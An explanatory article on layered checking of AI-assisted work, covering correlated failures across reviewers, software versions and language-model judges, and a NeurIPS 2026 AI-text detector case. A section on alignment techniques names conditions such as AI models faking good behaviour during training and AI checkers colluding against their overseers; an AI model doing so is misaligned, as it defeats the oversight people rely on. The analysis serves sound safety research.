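# Layered oversight of AI-assisted work and how failures pass between layers

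## Why the checking of AI-assisted work is divided into layers

Layered oversight means putting a piece of work through several separate checks before anyone relies on it. Hospitals and banks have done this for decades. Journals, courts and AI companies now do the same for work made with the help of AI, especially large language models, the systems behind chatbots, which write fluent text and computer code on request. This work is hard to check partly because a model's false statements read just like its true ones, so a checker cannot tell from the tone which sentences need attention.

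A layer is one check in a series, with its own evidence, checker and power to stop the work. Four layers recur across institutions. Detection is automated testing of the work itself, such as a search for AI-written text or for references that do not exist. In a disclosure questionnaire, the makers of the work must state how they used AI and how they checked its output. Peer review is judgment by qualified people who did not make the work. In named attestation, an identified person states that the work is sound and can be held to account for that statement. Few institutions use all four, and the order varies.

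### One report, four checks

In an invented example, a health ministry wants to know whether home visits by nurses keep elderly patients out of hospital. The analyst writing the report has a language model search the literature, write the code that merges the hospital records and draft most of the text. The draft reads well, but it cites a trial that never took place, describes a sensitivity analysis (a rerun of the numbers under different assumptions) that nobody ran, claims a real trial found a benefit when it did not, and relies on a line of code that counts some hospital admissions twice.

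Detection comes first. The ministry's software looks up every reference in bibliographic databases and finds no match for one, so the analyst removes it. Such faults have become common enough to justify this check. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (Castellacci, Ciarli and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit of 2.5 million papers in the medical index PubMed that found one fabricated reference per 277 papers in the first weeks of 2026, compared with one per 2,828 in 2023.

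Other detectors test claims. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on accountability for language models, describes two methods. In one, the operator puts the same question to the model many times and measures how much the answers vary; wide variation suggests guesswork. In the other, software compares each claim with a trusted set of documents. In the review's worked example, the documents support three claims out of four, a score of 0.75. The operator has set the threshold at 0.85, so the answer goes to a human. The first method misses errors that the model repeats on every try, and the second works only where somebody has assembled documents that contain the right answer. The operator must also choose where to set the threshold, since a higher one catches more faults but also flags more sound work.

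All of these checks examine the finished text, so they cannot show whether the analyst read the trials or whether anyone ran the sensitivity analysis. Running the software costs the ministry almost nothing per report. The main burden comes from false alarms and falls on the author, who has to prove that a sound passage is sound.

Next the ministry sends the analyst a questionnaire asking which parts the AI produced and how she checked each one. When she goes through the analyses, she finds no output from the sensitivity analysis, so she cuts the paragraph about it. She writes that she ran the code and it worked, which is true in the sense that no error message appeared, but the double count remains. The questionnaire shows the ministry the process only as the analyst understands it and is willing to describe it.

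Disclosure depends on authors' willingness, which is a serious limit. According to Castellacci and colleagues, only 1.5% of medical manuscripts disclose help from a language model, and revealing such help lowers a manuscript's perceived quality by 0.32 points on a five-point scale. Disclosure therefore puts the author at a disadvantage, though it benefits the research system as a whole. The form takes the author perhaps an hour to complete and requires very little work from the institution unless somebody reads the answers.

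Asking for data can still do some good by itself. For nine months, the editors of the journal *Anaesthesia* asked researchers whose randomised trials were under review for anonymised data on each patient. *Ask, and it shall be given you* (Bramley, 2024) analysed 68 of these submissions. Researchers supplied data for 59, and for six (9%) they reported, without further prompting, that they had found errors in their own manuscripts. Bramley interprets this as a sign that authors check their work when they expect scrutiny. Six cases without a comparison group cannot establish that, but the mechanism is plausible and is probably the best argument for asking.

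Then two specialists in the care of the elderly review the report. One of them knows the misquoted trial and points out that it found no benefit, so the claim is removed. Reviewers can judge whether an argument holds and whether it fits what the field knows. But neither specialist checks the hospital records or the code, because the ministry did not send them, which is normal. Of the 68 manuscripts in Bramley's sample, 53 had no statement on whether patient data were available, and 66 had none on code.

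The missing files matter a good deal because false data is harder to detect without them. The news site Medical Brief reports on Carlisle, an editor who screened submitted trials for false data. When he had only the summary tables, he judged 2% of trials to contain flawed data and 1% to be "zombies", his word for trials beyond rescue. When he had the patient-level data, he found zombies more often than the one in ten he had expected. Which trials he had data for may explain part of that gap, but probably not all of it. Review is also the slowest check. It takes hours or days of expert time, which journals mostly do not pay for, so the reviewers and their employers bear the cost.

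Finally, the ministry's head of analysis signs a statement that the report is sound. He chooses what to check before signing. If he reruns the code against the records, he will find that hospital admissions were counted twice. If he only reads the summary and notes that nobody has raised anything further, the ministry gains someone to hold responsible but learns nothing about admissions. Signing takes a minute, while a check that would justify the signature might take a week, and his own job is at risk. He signs after reading only the summary, and the report goes out with the double count.

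### Why not one thorough check

A single person who reran the code, read every source and questioned the analyst would have caught all four faults, but would have spent about as long on the report as the analyst did, and possibly longer. Celik and Al-Hashimi (2026) note in *Managing Verification Debt* that a model can produce an explanation or an analysis in moments, while an expert may need days to investigate one short assumption in it. They use "verification debt" to mean the unfinished checking of claims that later work already relies on. The person who saves time by using AI often doesn't do this checking, and so has little reason to keep the debt small.

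The simplest reason to put quick screening before expert review is that expert time is scarce. Suppose a ministry receives 1,000 reports a year, and each takes software a minute to check and a reviewer eight hours. If the software sends back 150 reports for broken references before review, about 17 hours of machine time saves reviewers up to 1,200 hours on drafts they would have had to return anyway. The other 850 may still have flaws the software does not test for, which is easy to forget once they are marked as passed.

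Checking is also divided because the evidence is in different places. An institution has to ask several parties if it wants database lookups, the author's memory of the process, a specialist's knowledge of the field and the raw files.

People are also poor at checking their own work because they read what they meant to write. The same problem arises when a researcher develops work in conversation with a model. Celik and Al-Hashimi warn that when claims support only each other, repeating them provides no independent corroboration.

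The last reason is that a named person can be sanctioned. Nobody can fine or dismiss a piece of software, and an anonymous reviewer risks little. Unlike the other checkers, a named person can also decide that a remaining doubt is acceptable and answer for that decision. Celik and Al-Hashimi build their proposal around decision gates, where someone accountable must either resolve the outstanding debt or explicitly accept it before the work proceeds.

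### Swiss cheese and its critics

The standard picture of layered defences comes from accident research. In *Human error*, written for doctors, the psychologist James Reason (2000) compared each defence to a slice of Swiss cheese, with the holes as its weaknesses. Unlike the holes in real cheese, these keep opening, closing and moving. A hole in one slice usually does no harm. An accident happens when the holes in many slices line up for a moment and a hazard passes through.

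Reason traced the holes to two sources. Active failures are the slips, mistakes and rule violations of people in direct contact with the patient or the system, and their effects are usually short-lived. Latent conditions come from earlier decisions by designers, managers and writers of procedures, and can lie dormant for years. The ministry's head of analysis signing without checking is an active failure. The ministry's habit of not sending code to reviewers is a latent condition that will still be present for the next report.

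Safety researchers have criticized Reason's Swiss cheese model since the early 2000s, and *Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee and Le Coze, 2020) reviews their objections. Erik Hollnagel and Sidney Dekker find the model too linear and static, and Dekker argues that such thinking leads managers to perfect each component and lose sight of the whole. Nancy Leveson objects that it assumes the barriers are independent. Others complain that it doesn't explain what counts as a slice or a hole in a real workplace. The criticism that the model is static applies more to the famous drawing than to Reason's text, in which the holes move. Reason replied that he never meant the model as a scientific theory that an experiment could refute.

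Larouzee and Le Coze defend the Swiss cheese model as a picture that people from different trades can share, but people do not all understand it the same way. Perneger (2005), in *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*, surveyed 85 health-care quality professionals who said they knew the model well. When asked how to make a system safer, 89% chose plugging a hole and 32% chose adding a slice, though both answers fit the model.

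Leveson's point about independence matters most here, and people who teach the model concede it. *Swiss Cheese Model*, a glossary entry from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, uses the example of surgery on the wrong side of the body. Staff label the side on the X-ray, the surgeon marks the site when first meeting the patient, and the team checks the mark again in the operating room. In an emergency, these checks can all fail together. A hurried technician may mislabel the X-ray, and the surgeon may first meet the patient unconscious on the operating table. The protection that several layers give therefore depends on how often they miss the same error.

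### Five ways a failure spreads

A fault can get past several layers, or around them, by five routes. The examples are invented.

- Shared cause: one fact, tool or assumption makes several layers fail on the same item. The author and the reviewer both ask the same language model whether a trial supports a claim, and both receive the same wrong yes.
- Reliance: a checker looks less closely because another check exists. A reviewer skips the reference list because the software has already passed it.
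- Overload: one layer sends the next more items than it can examine properly. A detector flags 400 drafts in a week, and the two people who handle flags clear the last 300 by title.
- Bypass: an item reaches its users without passing through a layer that was there to check it. A minister quotes the draft in a speech while the reviewers are still reading.
- Re-entry: an error that passed every check becomes a source for later work. Next year's report takes the doubled admissions figure from this year's, and its reviewers find a genuine government publication behind the number.

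The distinctions matter because each kind of failure needs a different remedy. Reliance and overload both lead to superficial checks, but adding staff relieves only overload. It doesn't help if a reviewer believes someone else is checking the references. Better reviewers don't help when work bypasses them.

Shared causes of error are hard to remove, even by having a second model from a different company check the first. Castellacci and colleagues cite a study in which leading models from four providers made errors in chemistry and physics that correlated above 0.8, where 1 is perfect correlation. That study's researchers attributed this to overlapping training data. Re-entry can make the problem worse because papers written with AI join the literature on which developers train the next models, so one published error may turn up in several checkers at once.

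### Sign-off and review

Institutions often record a formal sign-off and a substantive review in the same box on a form. A formal sign-off confirms that the required steps took place: the software ran, the author answered the questions, two reviewers reported, and the right official signed. In a substantive review, someone examines evidence about the work itself and could come to a different verdict. Anyone reading the form can tell the two apart by asking what the signer opened and what would have happened if the signer had said no.

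Formal sign-off makes bypass visible, leaves a record, and may push the signer to check the work for fear of blame, much as the request for data seems to have pushed some of Bramley's authors. If the signer doesn't check, sign-off adds liability but no information. Similarly, AHRQ notes that the surgeon's mark offers no real protection when the team rushes it. In a review of 122 studies, Chaturvedi and colleagues found that human oversight of AI is under-specified. Authors call for it without stating which person reviews the work, on what evidence, and with what authority to overrule.

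### A two-person check required by law

The European Union's AI Act answers those questions more fully than most rules do, at least for one technology. *Article 14*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, covers human oversight of high-risk AI systems. Its fifth paragraph deals with remote biometric identification, which means identifying people from a distance, for instance by matching faces in camera footage against a database. An organisation using such a system may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

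As written, this is substantive review. The word "separately" is there to prevent one person from relying on the other, and the fourth paragraph adds that a system's overseers must be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. The article does not specify what the two people should look at. If both compare the same blurred image with the same database photograph, they share a source of error, and the second check adds little. The Act's recital on the rule, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, also allows both verifiers to come from one organisation and one of them to be the system's operator. The requirement does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate, although a false match in those fields can deprive a person of their liberty.

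The rule does not apply yet. It was due to apply on 2 August 2026, the date Chaturvedi and colleagues still give for the Act's high-risk obligations. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the group of systems that includes remote biometric identification. The same law clarifies a grace period for models of which the maker lawfully sold at least one unit before the cut-off. Further units of such a model are exempt from the new obligations as long as its design stays the same. Some systems already on the market may therefore not need the two-person check until they are redesigned.

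## How often several checks miss the same error

Nancy Leveson objected that the Swiss cheese model assumes independent barriers. Years earlier, she and John Knight had tested the same assumption on software in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Some engineers hoped to make programs extremely reliable by having separate teams write versions of the same program and having the computer take a majority vote on the output. They called this N-version programming. By then, Airbus already ran two versions side by side to control the slats and flaps of its A310. The gain in reliability depends on the versions failing independently, meaning that one version's failure on an input makes another's failure on it neither more nor less likely.

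### Twenty-seven versions of one program

In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, nine students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine each wrote a program from the same specification. The program had to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students worked alone and were told not to discuss the project, and each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared their output with that of a heavily tested reference program. A program failed on an input if any of its 241 results differed from the reference program's.

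Of the 27 programs, 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of inputs, and six of those never failed. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, whereas independent failures at the same individual rates would have produced only about 126 such inputs. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level by a wide margin.

The common faults involved programs from both universities, so a shared teacher can't explain them. Some of the mistakes are understandable. A program can test whether three points lie on a straight line by checking whether the angle they form is zero or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. Four others assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is equivalent to comparing the angles, but the computer's rounding makes this fail in borderline cases.

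Voting still helped a good deal. Single programs failed on about 700 inputs per million on average, and majority votes among three programs failed on about 40. If the programs had failed independently, the votes would have failed on roughly one. Reliability also varied a lot around the average. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) point out in *Modelling software design diversity* that some of the three-program systems were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

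Advocates of N-version programming, chiefly Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles, and three of his former students, disputed the result for years. They argued that the problem was too small, the testing inadequate and the programming "casual", and that a stricter process would have removed most of the faults. In their own study of six programs, they found only one identical pair among the 82 faults they removed before acceptance.

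In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990), Knight and Leveson answered that a vote goes wrong when programs fail on the same input, and that faults that look quite unrelated can cause this. Counting identical faults therefore doesn't test independence, and they found no evidence that the UCLA team had run such a test. They also noted that UCLA's 64-page specification prescribed the algorithms, which left its programmers less room to differ.

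The strongest evidence supporting Knight and Leveson is a NASA-led experiment with 20 programs from four universities, which also rejected the assumption that programs fail independently. John Kelly, one of the critics, was on the team. The complaint about using students as programmers is fair, but UCLA used students too. Programs of a few hundred lines can't show how professional teams would do on large systems, and Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the problem they had tested.

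### Why separate checks miss the same things

Two people who never speak to each other can still miss the same error if it is hard to see. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) built a mathematical model on this idea in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*. They modelled programs that fail on inputs, but Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000) showed in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* that the same mathematics describes checks that miss errors.

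Let m₁(x) be the chance that one check misses a particular error x, and m₂(x) the chance that another check misses it. If the checkers work separately, both miss that error with probability m₁(x) × m₂(x). Averaging over all errors, each weighted by how often it occurs, gives:

P(both miss) = E[m₁ × m₂] = E[m₁] × E[m₂] + Cov(m₁, m₂)

E stands for the average, so E[m₁] × E[m₂] is the result of multiplying the two checks' average miss rates. The covariance, Cov, is positive when both checks tend to miss the same errors, and negative when each tends to catch the errors the other tends to miss.

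Suppose two checks each miss 20% of errors. Multiplying these rates suggests that 4% get past both. But suppose 10% of the errors are hard and each check misses 92% of them, while the other 90% are easy and each check misses 12% of them. Each check still misses 20% of errors overall. Both checks miss a hard error with probability 0.92 × 0.92, or 0.846, and an easy one with probability 0.12 × 0.12, or 0.014. Both checks therefore miss 0.1 × 0.846 + 0.9 × 0.014, or 9.8%, of all errors. The covariance accounts for the extra 5.8 percentage points.

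Nearly seven in eight of the errors that get past two checks are hard to catch, so another check of the same kind achieves little. A third check lowers the joint miss rate only to 7.9%. Ten such checks would still miss about 4.3% of errors, whereas multiplying their individual miss rates would give one in ten million.

When both checks use the same method, m₁ and m₂ are the same function, and the covariance becomes the variance of that function, which can't be negative. Eckhardt and Lee proved that the checks then miss errors independently only if every case that arises in use is equally hard. Hardly any real set of errors meets this condition. Repeating a check therefore almost always catches fewer errors than multiplying the miss rates would suggest, even if the checkers have no contact.

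### Checks that miss different things

Checks are less likely to miss the same error if their methods have trouble with different kinds of errors. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to versions that teams develop by different methods, each with its own pattern of difficulty. The covariance between these patterns can be negative, and two checks together then miss fewer errors than they would if they failed independently.

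In one experiment, researchers planted eight faults in each of two simulated railway signalling programs. They trained some computer science students to find faults by reading the code and others to find them by running tests. The analysis included 27 readers and 36 testers. In one program, the readers missed 44% of the faults on average and the testers missed 49%. Multiplying these rates gives a 21.7% chance that a reader and a tester would both miss a fault, but Littlewood and colleagues calculated 17.9%, because the two groups struggled with different faults. For example, 15% of readers and 94% of testers missed one fault, while 81% of readers and 28% of testers missed another.

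By the same calculation, two code readers would miss 25.3% of the faults and two testers 32.9%. Replacing the second reader with a tester therefore helps, although the testers were worse on average. In the other program the covariance was slightly positive, yet one reader and one tester would still miss fewer faults than two readers or two testers. These joint figures come from combining the two groups' miss rates fault by fault; no reader and tester checked a program in sequence. With only eight faults per program, the figures are more useful for illustrating the mechanism than for predicting the size of its effect.

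The methods have to differ in substance. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that minor differences in the programmers' working environment would do little to reduce correlated failures. Putting two reviewers of the same PDF in different offices probably wouldn't help much either. For the nurse-visit report from the previous section, rerunning the code against the hospital records would be a more useful check than having a third specialist read the text.

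### Measuring the overlap

An institution can measure dependence directly by planting known errors. For example, it puts 100 errors into otherwise sound work, sends the work through both layers and records which errors each one misses. If each layer misses 20 and both miss 10 of the same errors, the joint miss rate is 10%, compared with the 4% expected if the layers missed errors independently. This method also counts errors that nobody finds, since the institution knows where it put them. Its weakness is that invented errors may be easier or harder to catch than natural ones. The railway researchers dealt with this by planting faults they had seen during fieldwork at signalling contractors.

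Results are best recorded error by error, because pooling errors into classes treats all the errors in a class as equally hard and so hides part of the dependence between checks. When Littlewood and colleagues pooled the railway faults into two broad classes, their estimate of how often two code readers would both miss a fault fell from 24.4% to 20.7%.

The other method needs no planted errors, only two reviewers who work separately. Ecologists have long used it to estimate animal populations from repeated captures. If one reviewer finds n₁ errors, the other finds n₂, and m of these are the same, then the total number N is about n₁ × n₂ / m. This is because the second reviewer found a share m/n₁ of the errors the first one found, and presumably found the same share of all errors. If the reviewers find 20 and 15 errors with 10 in common, they have found 25 different errors out of an estimated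 30, so both missed about five.

That presumption fails when reviewers share blind spots. Errors that are easy for one reviewer are then easy for the other, so the overlap m is large and the estimate of N is too small. In the worked example with hard and easy errors, suppose there are 1,000 errors. Each reviewer finds 800, and about 698 of these are found by both. The formula estimates a total of 917. Together the reviewers have found 902 distinct errors, so about 15 seem to remain, but the true number is 98. A high overlap can therefore mean that little is left to find or that both reviewers are looking in the same places, and we can't tell which from the counts alone.

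### When an extra layer makes things worse

*The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), by the political scientist Scott Sagan, argues that an additional check can reduce safety, not just waste money. Sagan's case was security at nuclear facilities, where the obvious response to a threat is to hire more guards. He described three ways this can backfire.

- Common-mode errors: an added component can itself bring down the whole system. Every new guard is one more person who might help a thief, and knows the defences from the inside.
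- Social shirking: this is Sagan's term for reliance, here among guards who count on one another.
- Overcompensation: people who feel better protected take more risks. A ministry that adds an AI detector may start accepting reports it would once have thought too hasty to publish, and end up with more errors than before.

The formula for joint misses doesn't account for these effects, because it treats each check's miss rate as fixed. With shirking, adding a second check raises the miss rate of the first. Suppose two checkers each miss 20% of errors when working alone, but 40% once they know about each other. Even if their misses are fully independent, both will miss 16% of errors, which is only slightly better than one checker working alone. Overcompensation raises the base rate of errors, which miss rates don't measure. Sagan's argument shows that these effects are possible, but their size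 has to be measured case by case.

### Language models that make the same mistakes

Language models now often check the work of other language models, and a common precaution is to use a checker from a different company. To test how different models are, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, against 33% for random picks among the three wrong options. In a larger set of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, the figure was 42%, against about 13% for random picks.

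Kim and colleagues found that models from the same developer agreed more on their errors. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even after accounting for shared developers and designs. Part of this may come from mistakes in the answer key, since two good models could both give the correct answer and be marked wrong. Still, the finding weakens the case that better models will make better cross-checks.

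Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, report the same trend using a measure that removes the agreement expected from accuracy alone. They also had nine models judge other models' answers without an answer key. Every judge gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after correction for accuracy. In one case, a large Qwen model accepted 71% of a small Qwen model's answers but 67% of a large Llama model's. The Llama model had scored higher than the small Qwen model on a multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%).

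Adding more judges does not solve the problem. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven model families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and counted the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. Kohli converted the average correlation between the judges' errors, φ, into a number of effective votes using the formula k / (1 + (k − 1)φ), where k is the number of judges. Nine judges with a correlation of 0.39 have 2.2 effective votes, and adding more judges with the same correlation would not raise that above about 2.6. The panel got 72.0% of the answers right, and its best member got 71.8%.

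Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. If their errors were independent, that figure would be about 0.02%. Some of these "errors" may be on sentences that people disagree about, but even on the items with the clearest human majority, the panel was equivalent to only 2.7 independent votes. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike. By a rough estimate, panels of ten people were equivalent to four to six independent votes, so human reviewers' errors also overlap, but less. Kohli's panel included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which are now well behind the best models. If the trend that Kim and Goel found has continued, newer panels would be no more independent.

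*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) tested 15 open-weight models, whose internals anyone can inspect, on five datasets. Pairs of models accepted the same false claim 13.3% of the time, based on their written verdicts. The rate fell to 9.1% with probes, which are simple classifiers that read a verdict from a model's internal activity. The drop came entirely from the probes' greater accuracy, since their errors were at least as correlated as those in the written verdicts.

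Pairing models from different families helped little. With one type of probe, it lowered the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate of shared false acceptances fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that rate rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The rate for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so the choice of pair matters much more than whether the two models come from different families. The formula for joint misses explains why, since a partner's higher error rate can cancel the benefit of its lower correlation. An institution choosing a second model should therefore check the model's miss rate on the relevant kind of error before considering who made it.

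Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They gave both models pairs of opposite claims, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. If both accept only the false claim, their answers look the same as if both were right. The method therefore gives only a minimum for shared errors, and for models trained to be consistent, that minimum can be close to zero even when the models share many errors.

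A different kind of AI judge may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models with decision models, a cheaper type of system for scoring work against a rubric. The language models repeated nearly all of the main decision model's confident errors. The data can't show whether the cause is shared training, an overly literal reading of the rubric or disagreement among the human raters. If the cause is the rubric or the raters, replacing the judge won't fix the errors.

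### Seven alignment techniques, seven ways to fail

AI developers also plan to layer several alignment techniques, which are methods for making an AI system behave as people intend, because none is fully reliable. Dung and Mai (2025) calculate in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* that ten techniques that each fail with probability 0.1 would all fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures are independent, and once in ten if they are perfectly correlated.

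They then asked which of seven conditions could defeat each of seven techniques:

- Cost: developers won't accept the expense or the loss of performance.
- Leap: AI capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly.
- Deception: a model learns early in training to fake good behaviour.
- Collusion: AI systems that should check each other cooperate against their overseers.
- Spread: training on a narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave broadly.
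- Judging: evaluating an answer is not much easier than producing it.
- Transfer: good behaviour in training carries over to new situations in dangerous ways.

In the table below, × means the condition could defeat the technique, – means it does not, and ? means it is unclear.

| Technique | Cost | Leap | Deception | Collusion | Spread | Judging | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on human ratings | – | × | × | – | × | × | × |
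| Training on AI ratings | – | × | × | × | × | × | × |
| Weak model supervises a stronger one | – | × | × | × | × | × | × |
| Two AIs debate before a human judge | ? | × | – | × | × | × | × |
| Editing a model's internal representations | – | – | × | – | – | – | × |
| "Scientist AI", which explains but does not act | × | ? | – | ? | – | – | – |
| Humans split tasks among weaker AIs, then train on the results | × | – | – | – | – | – | × |

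The three techniques that are cheapest to add to current training methods (the top three rows) share five of the seven weaknesses, so combining them adds less protection than combining three techniques with separate weaknesses would. Dangerous transfer threatens every technique except Scientist AI, which developers are unlikely to adopt because of its cost.

The entries are the judgments of two researchers, Dung and Mai, who call their analysis exploratory, and some are questionable. The table rules out deception and collusion as weaknesses of the technique in the last row, but they write that both could occur. A cross means only that failure is a real possibility. Two techniques with a cross in the same column may still fail on different occasions, so the table doesn't provide the covariance needed for a risk estimate.

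Debate and the editing of internal representations share only one weakness, dangerous transfer, so Dung and Mai recommend research on using them together. It is still unknown whether debate works in practice and whether the two techniques are compatible.

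## A conference that combined an AI detector with authors' declarations

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, has a track for position papers, which argue for a view instead of reporting new results. In 2026 the track's chairs checked submissions with an AI-text detector and compared the scores with what authors had declared about their use of AI. The chairs rejected nearly a fifth of the papers before peer review. They published their thresholds and tests, so outsiders can work out what each check contributed.

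### The rule and the declaration

The NeurIPS call for papers let authors use AI in their research but required humans to write most of the paper. AI could help only with "copy-editing or similar peripheral changes to the main text". The submission form required authors to state how they had used AI, if at all, and to attest by name that they had followed the rule. Authors who broke it risked desk rejection (rejection without review) of everything they had submitted to the track. The call didn't mention a detector, a score threshold or any duty to keep drafts.

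The chairs explained the rule in a June blog post, *AI-Generated Papers in the NeurIPS 2026 Position Paper Track* (NeurIPS, 2026). They wrote that AI-generated text is often slick but can depart from what the authors meant, and that reviewers then have to do the work of finding out. The track had little reviewing time to spare. In March, NeurIPS had reported that around 35% of the track's reviewers were unresponsive the year before, so the track needed a huge number of emergency replacements.

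So many papers seemed to break the rule that the chairs concluded declarations were not enough and also used Pangram, a commercial detector. In 2025, NeurIPS had considered each desk-rejected position paper in two independent passes. The 2026 criteria were the detector score, the declaration and the authors' other submissions, none of which required anyone to read the paper.

### How the detector scores a paper

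*Policy-Conditioned AI-Use Detection* (Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia, 2026) describes two main kinds of AI-text detector. Some calculate statistics such as how likely a language model would be to choose the same words. Others, including Pangram, are classifiers trained on labelled examples of human and machine writing. Both kinds can miss paraphrased AI text and make errors on types of writing they weren't built for. Earlier studies found that detectors wrongly flagged non-native English writers more often, and OpenAI withdrew its detector in 2023 because of low accuracy.

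Errors can also arise before the text reaches the classifier. When Pangram analysed papers from ICLR, another machine-learning conference, ordinary PDF software mishandled line numbers, images and tables. The company switched to a different tool and then stripped out the formatting, because language models tend to use a particular formatting style that alone could have caused false alarms.

Pangram has done well in outside tests. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025) audited four leading detectors, and according to Chicago Booth, the business school, only Pangram met the researchers' standard on text from all four language models they tried. The researchers advise institutions to first cap false alarms, for example at 0.5% of human writing, and then compare detectors at that cap. They also recommend regular audits because detectors, language models and tools for disguising AI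 text keep changing.

Pangram scores a paper by splitting it into windows, which are about 250 to 350 words long by default. It estimates the probability that each window contains AI-generated text and flags the window if the estimate exceeds 0.75. The paper's score is the percentage of windows flagged. A paper can therefore score 100% even if a person wrote some of its sentences.

In the chairs' first run, 273 of 969 submissions (28.2%) scored 100%. The share was 8.2% for the same track in 2025 and 2.1% for a sample of 2026 submissions to the conference's evaluations and datasets track. The chairs also tested 159 papers from before ChatGPT's release, and all scored below 50%. Those papers came from the 2022 meeting of FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing.

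### Why the chairs shortened the windows

Long windows can inflate the AI-use score. Suppose a language model wrote 100 words of a 300-word window and a person wrote the other 200. If Pangram flags the window, all 300 words count towards the score. If the same text were split into three 100-word windows, Pangram might flag only one.

Shorter windows also give the detector less text to judge. The chairs tested this on ten position papers they generated with ChatGPT. With the default windows, all ten scored 100%. With windows of about 100 words, the average score was 91%, and seven papers scored at least 90%. With windows of about 50 words, the average was 61.8%, and no paper reached 90%. The chairs chose 100 words.

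The share of real submissions scoring at least 90% then fell from 42.7% to 12.7%. Part of the drop presumably came from mixed papers whose human passages now counted as human, which was the purpose of the change. Part must have come from missed AI text, since three of the ten ChatGPT papers also fell below 90%. The published figures don't show how much each contributed, but both effects favoured authors.

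### Tests on ten passages

The chairs then tested whether Pangram could tell permitted from forbidden uses of AI. They took one random 100-word passage from each of ten FAccT 2022 papers and had OpenAI's GPT-5.5 alter it in ways that ranged from correcting the spelling to writing a new passage from a one-sentence plan. Pangram flagged none of the passages with permitted edits, even where the wording had changed substantially, and it flagged the clearly forbidden uses. In another test, the chairs cut the passages short and had the model complete them. Pangram never flagged a passage in which the model had written 20% or less.

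Those results are encouraging, but ten passages are too few to establish a low false alarm rate. If Pangram wrongly flagged 26% of such passages, a sample of ten would contain no false alarms about one time in twenty. The 159 older papers provide better evidence and, by the same standard, make a rate above 1.9% unlikely. But the chairs reported that test only for the default windows, and they published no scores with 100-word windows for whole papers that were certain to be human-written.

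Authors had some protection because a high score requires many flagged windows. A 5,000-word paper has about 50 windows of 100 words. If Pangram had an independent 5% chance of wrongly flagging each window, it would almost never flag 25 of them by mistake. But if the author's style resembles a language model's, Pangram may make the same error throughout the paper.

### How a declaration changed the threshold

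The chairs sorted the papers as follows, with scores as fractions of 1.

| Outcome | Score | Further condition | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected, no ordinary appeal | At least 0.9 | None | 77 |
| Rejected, no ordinary appeal | At least 0.8 | An author submitted several solo papers, at least one scoring this high, or an author had another desk rejection | 79 |
| Rejected, no ordinary appeal | At least 0.5 | The author declared no AI use or made no declaration | 22 |
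| Asked for evidence, rejected without it | At least 0.8 but below 0.9 | None | 123 |

The chairs thus rejected 178 papers (18.4%) outright and asked authors for evidence about another 123 (12.7%). The share of papers that scored at least 0.9 was also 12.7%, or about 123 papers, but that is a different group. The table's first row has only 77 of them, and the others were probably counted in the next two rows, whose conditions they could also meet.

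The third row links the two checks. A score of 0.5 alone had no consequences, but with a declaration of no AI use it led to rejection. The declaration therefore changed how much detector evidence the chairs required, rather than giving them a separate view of the paper. The chairs also used the detector to decide whether to believe the declaration, so a false alarm made a truthful declaration look false.

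In an invented example with three authors, the one who uses the least AI gets the worst result. Ana writes every word herself and declares no AI use, but the detector mistakenly gives her paper a score of 0.55, and the chairs reject it without ordinary appeal. Ben declares that he used AI for copy-editing, and his paper scores 0.79 and goes to review. Chloe makes the same declaration, but her paper scores 0.85, so the chairs invite her to prove that she followed the rule.

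There is a reasonable case for applying the lower threshold to authors who declared that they used no AI. None of the papers from before ChatGPT scored 50%, so such a score is hard to reconcile with that declaration. The argument doesn't cover authors who made no declaration, because they left the question blank rather than denying AI use. The chairs could also have asked these 22 authors for evidence, along with the other 123.

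The declaration affected many more papers than those 22. With 100-word windows, 62.3% of submissions, or about 600, scored at least 0.5. Subtracting the 301 papers in the table leaves about 300 that went on to review with at least half their windows flagged, presumably because their authors had declared some use of AI. They made up nearly half the papers that reached reviewers without further questions, so a reviewer would have been wrong to assume that the screening had left only human-written papers.

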